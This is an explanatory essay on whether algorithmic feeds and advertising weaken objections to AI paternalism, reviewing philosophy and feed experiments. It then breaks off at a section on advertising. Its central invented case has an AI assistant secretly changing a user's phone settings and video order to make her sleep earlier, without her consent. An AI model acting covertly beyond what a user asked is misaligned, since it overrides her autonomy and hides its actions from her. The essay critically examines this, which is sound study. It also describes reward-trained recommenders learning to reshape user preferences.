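# Existing algorithmic influence and the case against AI paternalism

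## What is the argument, and what is it an argument against?

AI paternalism is the use of an AI system to influence a person's choices or preferences for that person's own good, when the person has not asked for it. Most of the objections to it come from an older debate about paternalism by governments, doctors and employers. Advertisements and recommender systems (the software that selects and orders what people see on video, music and shopping services) already influence what people choose, and perhaps what they want. In a newer reply to the objections, some argue that because of this existing influence, there is less to object to when an AI system deliberately steers people, without force, towards things that are good for them.

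In an invented case, Ruth watches short videos in bed until about one most nights. The AI assistant on her phone handles her calendar and messages and can change the phone's settings. It infers from her late replies and missed mornings that she sleeps too little. It starts to dim the screen at eleven, hold back the video app's notifications until breakfast, and put slow, quiet clips at the top of the list when she asks for something to watch. Nobody tells her. After a month she is usually asleep by half past eleven. When she finds out, she is glad of the sleep but annoyed by what the assistant did. The company that runs it replies that the video feed had been steering her towards staying awake for years, and that the assistant only steered her in a better direction.

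The technology for AI paternalism is nearly available. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions and generates actions to suit them. The paper lists "Paternalistic AI" among the risks. Mihale-Wilson's *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (2025) points out that AI assistants increasingly act on users' behalf, often without the users' awareness.

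### Paternalism, nudges and feeds

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z if Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does it without Y's consent, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Ruth's assistant clearly meets the consent condition, since she has not consented to something she is unaware of. Whether it meets the motive condition is less clear, because a company may want a customer who sleeps well and also one who keeps paying. Dworkin himself asks whether this condition is too strong.

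The interference condition is the hardest to apply. Ruth can turn the brightness back up and scroll past the quiet clips, so it is unclear whether anyone has interfered with her liberty. Dworkin doubts that warning labels and similar measures interfere with anything, and thinks their defenders could say "benevolence" instead of "paternalism" and lose little. Other definitions are wider. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as with liberty, and Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, requires only that someone act for another person's good without that person's consent. The wider sense suits AI systems better, because most of what an assistant can do to Ruth leaves her options open.

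Paternalism can be coercive or it can preserve freedom of choice. A coercive assistant would lock the video app at eleven, much as the law makes people wear seat belts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend the second kind in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), arguing that institutions should try to steer people towards what is good for them and let anyone opt out. Which kind does more good depends on the people concerned. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) argues that the case for coercion gets stronger when nearly everyone errs, that the freedom-preserving kind often does better when people differ, and that antipaternalism makes most sense when people differ, have the information they need and have no relevant biases. A soft paternalist would allow less than either kind. For example, they would allow someone to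 stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge only to find out whether he knows about the damage. The equivalent for Ruth would be to show her the time and her sleep record, and then leave her alone.

The main tool of freedom-preserving paternalism is the *nudge*, a change in how options appear that predictably alters what people choose without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level, an employer enrols staff in a pension plan but lets them leave, or a road authority paints the lane lines closer together before a sharp bend so that drivers feel they are going faster and slow down. The setting in which people meet their options is a choice environment, and it is called *choice architecture* when someone arranges it with its effects on behaviour in mind. Sunstein counts warnings, reminders and GPS devices as nudges,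 but Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, exclude the mere provision of information, partly because it does not raise the ethical worries that nudging raises. Ruth's dimmed screen is a nudge on either view, but if the assistant hid the livelier videos altogether, that would not be a nudge because it would remove options.

A video feed is choice architecture too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that developers who train recommender systems by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, generally equate the reward with engagement, such as clicks. The order of the videos influences Ruth as the order of the dishes influences a cafeteria's customers, except that the target is engagement instead of health. When a business uses such techniques for profit, the result is a *market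 nudge*. Such a nudge may change preferences as well as behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat preference change as a side effect of behaviour change, and they distinguish preference change in general from the permissible kind and from outright manipulation. Ruth's behaviour changes when she watches later than she meant to, and her preferences would change if she came to want a life with more video in it.

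Sunstein and Thaler limit the paternalist to nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their model is a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen. Any paternalism therefore concerns means, not ends. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) applies the standard to three kinds of people. Some have a clear preference beforehand, like the heart patient who wants to take his pills but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. Others have a self-control problem and know it, like the smoker who wishes he had never started. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent agreed that they had some self-control problem.

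The hard cases are people with no settled preference, who come to like whatever the nudge gives them. Sunstein imagines a woman who would be content with a cheap health plan if that were the default, and just as content with an expensive one if that were the default instead. The standard can't determine which plan she should get, and Sunstein accepts that one then has to ask about her welfare directly. Whether the standard settles Ruth's case therefore depends on what she wanted beforehand. If she had been telling her friends for months that she wanted to stop at eleven, the assistant meets the standard easily. If she had no view about bedtimes, she might have been equally pleased with late nights and funnier videos. Sunstein is also explicit that the standard only limits what paternalists may do, and that a nudge that meets it is still paternalistic. So even if Ruth is glad of the sleep,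 the company may not have been entitled to arrange it.

### Four objections to AI paternalism

People oppose this kind of steering for different reasons, and an answer to one may be no answer to the others.

One reason is that whoever does the steering does not know what is good for the person. What outsiders take for a mistake might not be one. As Sunstein puts the point on behalf of his opponents in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, perhaps people simply like brownies and fudge. Perhaps the hour after midnight is the only one that Ruth has to herself. Hausman (2018) finds it obvious that people often judge badly even when they are trying to benefit themselves, but this does little to answer the objection, because the paternalist must also claim that someone else judges better. AI might supply some of the missing knowledge. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* examines whether AI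 can help to identify individual preferences and fit different nudges to different people. If it can, the knowledge objection weakens, though for a reason that has nothing to do with feeds and advertisements.

The autonomy objection is that steering reduces a person's capacity to form and pursue her own ends, though theories of autonomy differ on what that capacity requires. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes a passage in which Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch compare a driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt with a person who brushes his teeth under the influence of a subliminal message. The driver still makes a choice, though from fewer options, while the person brushing his teeth makes none. Hausman and Welch find nudging "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it lessens people's control over their own evaluations, even when it is for their benefit. By this reasoning,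 a locked app would be less objectionable in one respect than the quiet clips were, since Ruth would know that somebody had locked it.

Steering may also be disrespectful, even when it works and leaves the person's capacities intact. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that the wrong lies in acting on a negative judgement of someone's rational powers or willpower. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) replies on behalf of the state that a general law does not discriminate finely between individuals, so it carries less risk of stigma and avoids a bad dynamic between the two parties. That reply does little to defend Ruth's assistant, which acts on detailed information about her alone. Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a different account in *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026). Competent people have a right to control how others may use their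 bodies and property, and Parry argues that they have a similar right over their own good. Anyone who benefits them without adequately consulting their will is trespassing. If Parry is right, the company wronged Ruth even if nobody there thought badly of her.

The remaining objection concerns power. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, as Schmidt and Engelen describe it, A dominates B when A has power over B that neither B nor anyone acting on B's behalf suitably controls. A company that can shift Ruth's bedtime can shift other things too, and she has no say in which. The company still has this power when it uses it well, and no one can be sure that it will keep doing so. Sunstein favours AI "choice engines", tools that guide consumers while leaving them free to choose otherwise, but in *Brave New World?* (2025) he warns that self-interested actors might use them. In *Beneficent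 Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) treat domination and unjustified paternalism as separate ways in which AI assistance can go wrong. The distinction is useful because asking Ruth for permission might cure the disrespect but leave the company's power over her largely unchanged.

### The argument from existing influence

The company's answer to Ruth is a short form of an argument that runs as follows.

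1. Recommender systems and advertising already influence what people choose and, to some extent, what they want.
2. They do this mainly for profit, without people having asked for it.
3. Some such influence is unavoidable; or it has produced the very preferences that a paternalist would override; or people tolerate it; or it does them harm.
4. Where one of these things is true, objections to influence that aims at people's own good carry less weight.
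5. So the objections to AI paternalism carry less weight.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and how true it is depends on how far the influence reaches beyond clicks and purchases. Plenty of people accept it without accepting the conclusion. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable" and that AI designers should govern it, since they cannot prevent it. But they also propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and one of their tests is whether the person, looking back, endorses what happened. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI that actively supports human flourishing. In *Positive Alignment*, they too see a danger of paternalism, and they separate "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to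 help them towards their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals. Ruth's case is not consented guidance, because she authorised nothing.

The work is therefore in premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 contains four separate claims, and each gives a different version of the argument.

The **inevitability argument** is that some influence is unavoidable, so one may as well arrange it for people's good. In Sunstein and Thaler's example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could order the dishes to make customers best off, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to give them what they would choose on their own. An antipaternalist would favour the last policy, but Sunstein and Thaler think it is hard to carry out because, over some range, customers have no preferences before the director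 decides. Likewise, Ruth's screen must have some brightness at eleven o'clock, and her list of videos must have some order. The argument is mainly directed against the autonomy objection. If every arrangement influences Ruth, then leaving things as they are protects her autonomy less than it seems to. The argument does not address the possibility that the director is wrong about nutrition.

In a footnote to the same article, Sunstein and Thaler say that the autonomy argument is "undermined" because preferences sometimes depend on existing arrangements. The **shaped-preferences argument** develops this point, claiming that preferences produced by algorithms and advertising have less claim to respect. On this view, if the feed gave Ruth her wish for one more video, the assistant takes away nothing that was really hers. The argument bears on disrespect as well as autonomy, since overruling a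 wish that a video company produced is hardly an insult. But it strengthens the knowledge objection, because Ruth's own choices are much of the assistant's evidence about what is good for her, and if the feed has distorted them, the assistant has less evidence to rely on.

According to the **consistency argument**, anyone who tolerates commercial steering cannot object to benevolent steering. It is mainly a reply to the objections from disrespect and power. For years Ruth let a video company work on her attention without feeling insulted and without any say in how the company did it, so on this argument she has no reason to draw the line at an assistant that got her to sleep. But the argument is only about the objector's consistency, and she can become consistent by objecting to both. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry quotes a writer named Wilkinson who reasons this way about governments: "We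 don't like manipulation when it's done to sell us things", and we should like it no better from the state.

The **remedy argument** holds that benevolent steering is justified because it counteracts steering that harms people. Schmidt and Engelen observe that supermarkets and fast-food chains arrange their customers' surroundings for profit, and they argue that public nudges against this influence could give people more control over their choice environments. This turns the power objection into a reason for steering. Schmidt had made the case earlier in *The Power to Nudge*, on the condition that the nudging is transparent and under democratic control. Ruth's assistant met neither condition, so the company cannot simply adopt the argument.

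These arguments barely answer the knowledge objection. The remedy argument comes closest, because it is easier to know that a feed is making someone lose sleep than to know how she would best spend her evenings.

### What it would mean to lower the bar

If one of these versions succeeds, existing influence lowers the bar for AI paternalism, but "lowering the bar" could mean quite different things.

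If the shaped-preferences argument works, it weakens the autonomy objection to AI paternalism. Ruth's late-night choices would have been less autonomous than she thought, so the assistant could take away only a little autonomy, whatever the alternatives were.

It could also mean that the baseline for comparison changes while the objection stays as strong as before. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant reduces Ruth's autonomy by five units and the feed reduces it by four. Her loss from the assistant is five units compared with having neither, but only one compared with having the feed. The inevitability and remedy arguments both depend on changing the baseline in this way, and Schmidt and Engelen make the general point that the choice is often between different kinds of intentional choice architecture. But the figure of one is correct only if the assistant *replaces* the feed. Ruth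 has the assistant in addition to the feed, so both now steer her, and unless their effects on her autonomy cancel out, the total loss is closer to nine.

Formal work on changing preferences shows how much the baseline matters. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing, and if it does nothing, he returns to a state they label "natural". Ruth has no such state to return to, because when her assistant does nothing, she is left with the feed. Carroll and colleagues also propose a very cautious test. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, a policy passes only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences in the model. An assistant might fail that test if inaction meant an undisturbed evening but pass it if inaction meant three more hours of video.

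Finally, the burden of proof may shift. Mill put it on the paternalist whenever the person concerned is an adult of sound mind. Much of the recent literature still starts from antipaternalism as the status quo, as Begon (2016) notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*. Sunstein and Thaler would like to drop what they call the "less interesting question" of whether to be paternalistic and ask instead which influences to choose. A critic in Cato Unbound replies that this is itself a framing effect, because people tend to accept a problem as it is first presented to them, and those who present paternalism as inevitable take advantage of that. The consistency argument also shifts the burden, because the objector must then explain what makes the assistant so different.

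Changing who bears the burden of proof changes who wins when the evidence is thin, but it does not make steering any better or worse. The evidence is thin in Ruth's case because nobody asked her what she wanted. If the company bears the burden, it should have asked her. Otherwise, Ruth has to show that the assistant harmed her, which is hard after a month of good sleep.

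## How much do recommender systems change what people want?

The argument's first premise is that recommender systems already influence what people choose and want. Researchers have tested parts of this premise in experiments on thousands of people, and the results depend heavily on which outcome they measured. Writers on algorithmic influence often fail to distinguish four outcomes: *exposure* (what someone sees), *behaviour* (what she does), *attitudes* (her opinions on particular matters) and *lasting preferences* (what she still wants after the influence has stopped).

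Suppose the video feed starts showing Ruth clips about marathon running. She may watch them simply because they are at the top of the screen, which changes her behaviour. She may come to believe that marathons are healthier than she had thought, which changes an attitude. The feed has changed a lasting preference only if she comes to want to run one and still wants to a year after deleting the app. The earlier changes can occur without the later ones.

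Companies mostly record clicks and viewing time. A change in clicks is only weak evidence of a change in what people want, since someone can click on a clip just because it was easy to reach. Economists have traditionally treated a choice as revealing a preference, but if every choice did, any recommender system that changed people's clicks would by definition change what they want.

### How a recommender could change preferences

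A recommender system starts by selecting what people see. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, far more than anyone can look through, so each viewer chooses from the few she notices, which economists call her consideration set. The recommender largely determines what enters that set. This doesn't itself change her tastes, but people acquire many tastes by trying things, and she is unlikely to try what she never sees.

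Ruth's clicks then affect the ranking. If she clicks on a running clip because it was at the top, the system counts the click as evidence that she likes running, ranks similar clips higher, and collects more clicks. The system's estimate of her interest can grow while her actual interest stays the same. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, describe a similar loop in the viewer's own choices. When she watches a film, she learns something about similar films, so she is less unsure whether she will like them and more likely to choose them next time. She may end up watching a narrower range even though her tastes haven't changed. It is unclear how strong these loops are in practice, and *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the recent evidence on them as mixed and inconclusive.

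On social media, a brief exposure can also become a lasting one, because a person can choose to follow an account she saw because of the ranking. She then keeps getting the account's posts even if the ranking changes or she turns it off.

A *myopic* recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. A long-horizon recommender, usually trained by reinforcement learning, picks whatever will produce the most total engagement over a longer period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents the user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u<sub>t</sub>*, the item she picks as another list *x<sub>t</sub>*, and her engagement as their dot product, *u<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*. The long-horizon system maximises the sum of these products over time. Each product uses the preferences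 she has at that moment, so a system would score well if it completely replaced her preferences with ones that were easier to satisfy.

Some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people engage more when they hold them strongly. A user is also easier to satisfy if her habits become more regular, because the recommender can better predict what she will pick. So training can favour policies that make users more predictable, although nobody at the company intended this.

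Carroll and his co-authors demonstrated the effect on simulated users, who behaved more predictably with some preferences than with others. The long-horizon recommender drew users away from their starting preferences and concentrated them in one region of the preference space. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The long-horizon system scored 7.49 on engagement and the myopic one 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same choices by the users' starting preferences, the myopic system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon one −0.08, which means that users would originally have found the long-horizon system's content worthless. A long-horizon recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by the starting preferences.

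This shows that the incentive exists, but not that any real platform has acted on it. The researchers chose a setting in which a system would act on the incentive, and they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Carroll returned to the problem in 2024, in the paper with the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, but that work is also formal.

A company can't tell from its own records how much its recommender system changes what people want. When engagement rises, the system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have led them to behave in ways that raise its score. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), whose title refers to people's preferences about their own preferences, notes that these explanations are hard to tell apart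 when the system keeps learning from the people it influences. To separate them, someone has to randomly assign different feeds to similar people.

### Seven weeks on X

The most informative experiment of this kind took place on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this option to run a trial without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, with a survey before and after. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second.

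The trial was in effect two experiments. Before it began, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on by comparing chronological users who switched feeds with those who didn't, and the effect of turning it off by making the same comparison among algorithmic users.

Switching on the algorithmic feed changed several opinions. Participants who moved to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively (1.8 to 13.0). They were also 5.2 points less likely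 to have reduced their use of X (0.7 to 9.7).

Gauthier and his co-authors then combined the survey questions into broader measures. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely participants differ. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals where the article gives them and p-values otherwise. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feed had no effect.

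| Measure | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 (p = 0.15) |
| Investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 (p = 0.99) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 (p = 0.77) |
| All attitudes on policy and news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (p = 0.45) |
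| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (p = 0.82) | 0.00 (p = 0.88) |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 (p = 0.34) | 0.01 (p = 0.63) |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a normal distribution to about the 55th percentile. That is small for one person but could matter across an electorate. Neither experiment changed partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects over seven weeks. Party loyalty is also the measure closest to a settled commitment, and the researchers suggest that it may be too rigid to change that quickly.

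Switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on. A small sample cannot explain this, because the off experiment had about 3,760 participants and the on experiment about 1,200. For all attitudes combined, the estimate and p-value from the off experiment imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal.

To find out why, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts in each feed using a browser extension that some participants installed. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, a relative increase of about 20 percent, while liberal posts were 1 point more common. Posts from political activists were 5.9 points more common, and posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common, a fall of more than half.

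Participants then followed some of the accounts they came across. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 people. Switching the algorithm on raised the likelihood of following conservative accounts by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31), and conservative activists in particular by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these outcomes, since people kept the accounts they already followed.

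The researchers also examined these people's *chronological* feeds after the trial. Posts by conservative accounts took up 9 percentage points more of the feed (2.6 to 15.5) among those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than among those who had not. Switching back to the chronological setting would therefore not have restored their old feed.

There are reasons for caution about the mechanism. People who had sought out the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but the two groups may still differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, that make them react differently to the same posts. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.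 The results come from one platform under one owner, X in 2023, whose algorithm favoured one political side, so they may not apply elsewhere.

The trial also doesn't show how long the new attitudes last. Participants answered the closing survey while they were still being paid to use the assigned feed, and nobody surveyed them again after they were free to change it. The list of followed accounts demonstrably outlasts the algorithm. The claim that opinions do too is inferred from the off experiment, in which long-standing users of the algorithmic feed kept their views for seven weeks without it.

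### Why switching a feed off cannot show that it had no effect

Before the X trial, the best-known evidence on feeds and politics was a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. This result does not rule out the possibility that the algorithmic feeds had already affected users' politics.

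A trial that switches off people's feeds cannot distinguish a lasting effect on their opinions from no effect. Suppose a thousand people have used a feed for five years, and it has made them all slightly more hostile to immigration. Researchers then switch it off for half of them. If the opinion has stuck, both halves still hold it at the end of the trial, and the difference between them is zero. The difference would also be zero if the feed had never changed anyone's mind.

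Such a trial measures the effect of a few more weeks of a feed on people who have already used it for years. A null result counts against the idea that people's opinions depend on daily exposure to the feed and would drift back once it stopped. It also suggests that users who dislike what a feed has done to their views should not expect much from changing the setting.

The Meta study had the same design and result as the half of the X trial that turned the algorithm off. If Gauthier and his co-authors had run only that half, they too would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect, a conclusion their full results contradict. Their proposed mechanism could also explain the Meta result, because Facebook and Instagram users switched to chronological feeds would have kept following the accounts and pages that the algorithm had led them to.

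But this only removes a reason to think that Meta's feeds had no effect, without showing that they had one. Meta's algorithms may have favoured neither side, or the accounts that people found through them may have been less persuasive. Trials in which people leave a platform altogether help somewhat, because they remove the followed accounts along with the ranking. One such trial in 2018 found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, found a fall in self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These trials measure the effect of the whole platform, including friends' posts and time spent, so they cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm. Re-ranking posts within X's feed did change affective polarisation in a randomised trial, but the researchers had designed that ranking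 themselves.

Measuring the full effect of a feed would require people who had never used it, and they are hard to find. Even the chronological users in the X trial may have used the algorithmic feed at some point, since it was the default. If so, the trial may understate the effect of first exposure.

### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

Critics of YouTube have made the stronger claim that its recommendations radicalise people by leading them to ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this claim in four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. They built a site that resembled YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations. In the first three experiments, each participant started with an assigned "seed" video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose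 each subsequent video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Participants could skip ahead after thirty seconds.

The researchers varied the mix of recommendations. The balanced version offered two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other side. The slanted version offered three on the same side and one on the other, imitating a filter bubble, in which people mainly meet views like their own. Participants reported their opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), about a week before the session and again straight afterwards.

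The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberal participants chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservative participants chose by 12 points. Much of this change follows from the mix of videos on offer, since someone choosing at random would also have moved by about 12 points in the direction of the slant. The slant also affected how long some moderates watched. Those who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in another.

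In most comparisons, the slant had no detectable effect on policy opinions, trust in the media or feelings about the parties. The exceptions were small and came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted version moved conservatives by 0.03 on the scale and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. The starting video itself also had some detectable effects on moderates, so opinions could change.

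The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommended videos become increasingly extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed at one level or became steadily more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions, although whether the videos were liberal or conservative did affect moderates' opinions. The real recommendations the researchers had collected from YouTube did not become more extreme. If anything, YouTube recommended slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones.

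The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for the field. The researchers reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments published in *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some short exposures have changed opinions even on entrenched issues like immigration. The recommender experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations will change many people's politics.

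These experiments are much weaker evidence about years of use, as Liu and her co-authors acknowledge. Suppose one session moves someone by 0.005, far too little for the experiments to detect. If the effect lasted and added up, forty sessions would move that person by 0.2, a fifth of the scale. If it wore off by the next morning, there would be no lasting change. A study of single sessions cannot distinguish the two cases. The site also did not adapt its recommendations to people's viewing histories, and the experiments could have missed a small group of highly susceptible people.

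Differences between the two experiments help explain why their results differ. The X trial lasted seven weeks, asked partly about news topics on which people may not yet have had firm views, and used an algorithm that favoured one side. Above all, people on X could follow accounts and so change what they saw for the rest of the trial. The imitation YouTube experiment lasted no more than half an hour, too short for following accounts to have this effect, which Gauthier and his co-authors consider the most important step.

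### Films and music

Politics is an odd place to look for changes in what people want, because most people spend more of their evenings on entertainment. Studies of films and music are closer to Ruth's case, though most of them measure what people watch or listen to rather than what they want.

Netflix fills its home page with films it expects the viewer to like. If she watches one, it is hard to say whether she did so because it was recommended or because it suited her. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), by a team made up mainly of Netflix employees, uses a statistical model of two million American users to try to separate the two. To check the model, the researchers used an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories of title. This made each category more or less prominent, and the researchers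 observed which titles gained or lost viewing as a result. The model's predictions of these shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental estimates.

According to the model, random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent, a list of the most popular titles by 12 percent, and the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4 percent. These are estimates, since the experiment did not test any of these alternatives. They suggest that most viewing would continue even without any personalisation.

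The researchers also compared the chance that a user watches a title recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51 percent of the gap came from selection, meaning the system recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 42 percent came from targeting, meaning the system picks people on whom the recommendation has an unusually large effect. Only 7 percent came from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody.

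Half of the apparent influence therefore seems to be the viewer's own taste. But the model estimates her taste from everything she has watched before, and earlier recommendations helped determine what she watched, so some of what counts as selection today may be the result of earlier influence. The study cannot measure how much, because it was designed to explain viewing, not to trace where tastes come from.

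The field experiment by Aridor and colleagues tests more directly how a recommendation affects a person. It ran for six months on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the system rated highest for that user into three groups. The system could recommend films from the first group. Films from the second appeared only in surveys, which asked users how good they expected a film to be and how sure they were. This drew users' attention to the films without recommending them. The third group was a control.

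Users watched 1.2 percent of the control films. Drawing attention to a film raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points. Attention therefore accounts for only a small part of a recommendation's effect, and the surveys suggest that information accounts for the rest. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and brought their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It also made them 4.5 points more likely to open the film's details page, from a baseline of 1.2 percent, whereas attention alone had no such effect. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, reports that information mattered more than widening the range of films people considered, particularly for less experienced consumers.

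Learning that a film is good is different from coming to want a different sort of film. If Ruth likes slow thrillers and the site tells her about one, her behaviour changes, but only because she can better satisfy the preference she already had. A recommender can therefore have a large effect on what people do without changing what they want. MovieLens has no commercial reason to mislead anyone, but a company could raise people's expectations in the same way for whatever it wanted them to watch. They would then be misinformed, but their tastes would be the same.

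*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) is the only one of these studies that set out to measure tastes over time. The researchers asked Spotify users to choose an unfamiliar genre and explore it in four sessions over six weeks. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. Everyone began with a playlist from their chosen genre. A randomly selected half received one close to their existing taste, and the others received one more typical of the genre. From the second session on, participants could use a slider to adjust the balance between the two.

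The initial playlist was a nudge, and its effect on the slider faded quickly. People who started with the more typical playlist set the slider slightly further from their old tastes in the second session, but the initial playlist made little difference by the later sessions. Showing people their previous slider setting did not keep them at that setting either.

Liang and Willemsen compared each person's most-played tracks at the start and after six weeks, using four features of the sound, such as energy and danceability. On average, the tracks had moved a little closer to the chosen genre, by 0.034 on a distance measure that mostly ran from 0 to 1. The shift was larger among people who started with the more typical playlist.

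It is doubtful that this was a change of taste. The researchers say they cannot rule out outside causes, and there was no comparison group without the tool. They had also asked participants to listen to the playlists, so the most-played tracks may partly reflect that request. The change was larger among those who used Spotify less often, as one would expect if the playlists made up more of their listening. The contrast between the two initial playlists is better evidence because participants were assigned to them at random, but it too concerns what people played during the trial. Finding out whether they had acquired a taste for the genre would have required checking their listening again some months after the playlists stopped.

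### From habits to values

The premise is well supported for exposure and behaviour, since recommenders affect what people see, watch and follow, sometimes strongly. For attitudes, it holds in some cases. The best evidence is a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation in views on policy priorities and current events after seven weeks on one platform. Party loyalty did not change over the same period.

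There is little direct evidence either way on whether recommenders change more basic values, such as how much someone cares about their health, family or free time. The experiments didn't measure these values, none lasted longer than six months, and nearly everyone who took part had probably used recommenders for years beforehand. If feeds change values slowly over a decade, experiments like these would miss it. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to think that values are safe from feeds, but it also doesn't support arguments that depend on feeds having already changed them.

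The company that runs Ruth's assistant can reasonably say that the video feed influenced when she went to bed. It could add, with less confidence, that the feed changed some of her opinions and led her to channels she still follows. To claim that the feed made her want to spend her evenings watching videos, it would need evidence that these studies do not provide.

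## How much does advertising change what people want?

Advertising is far older than recommender systems, and researchers have much more data on it. Most of the data are about sales, though, and sales, like clicks, are weak evidence of a change in what people want, because people can buy something new to satisfy a desire they already had. Suppose Ruth's video feed shows her advertisements for a brand of running shoe, and a month later she buys a pair. Economists have three accounts of why advertising works, and only one of them implies that the advertisements changed what Ruth wants.

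### Persuasion, information and complements

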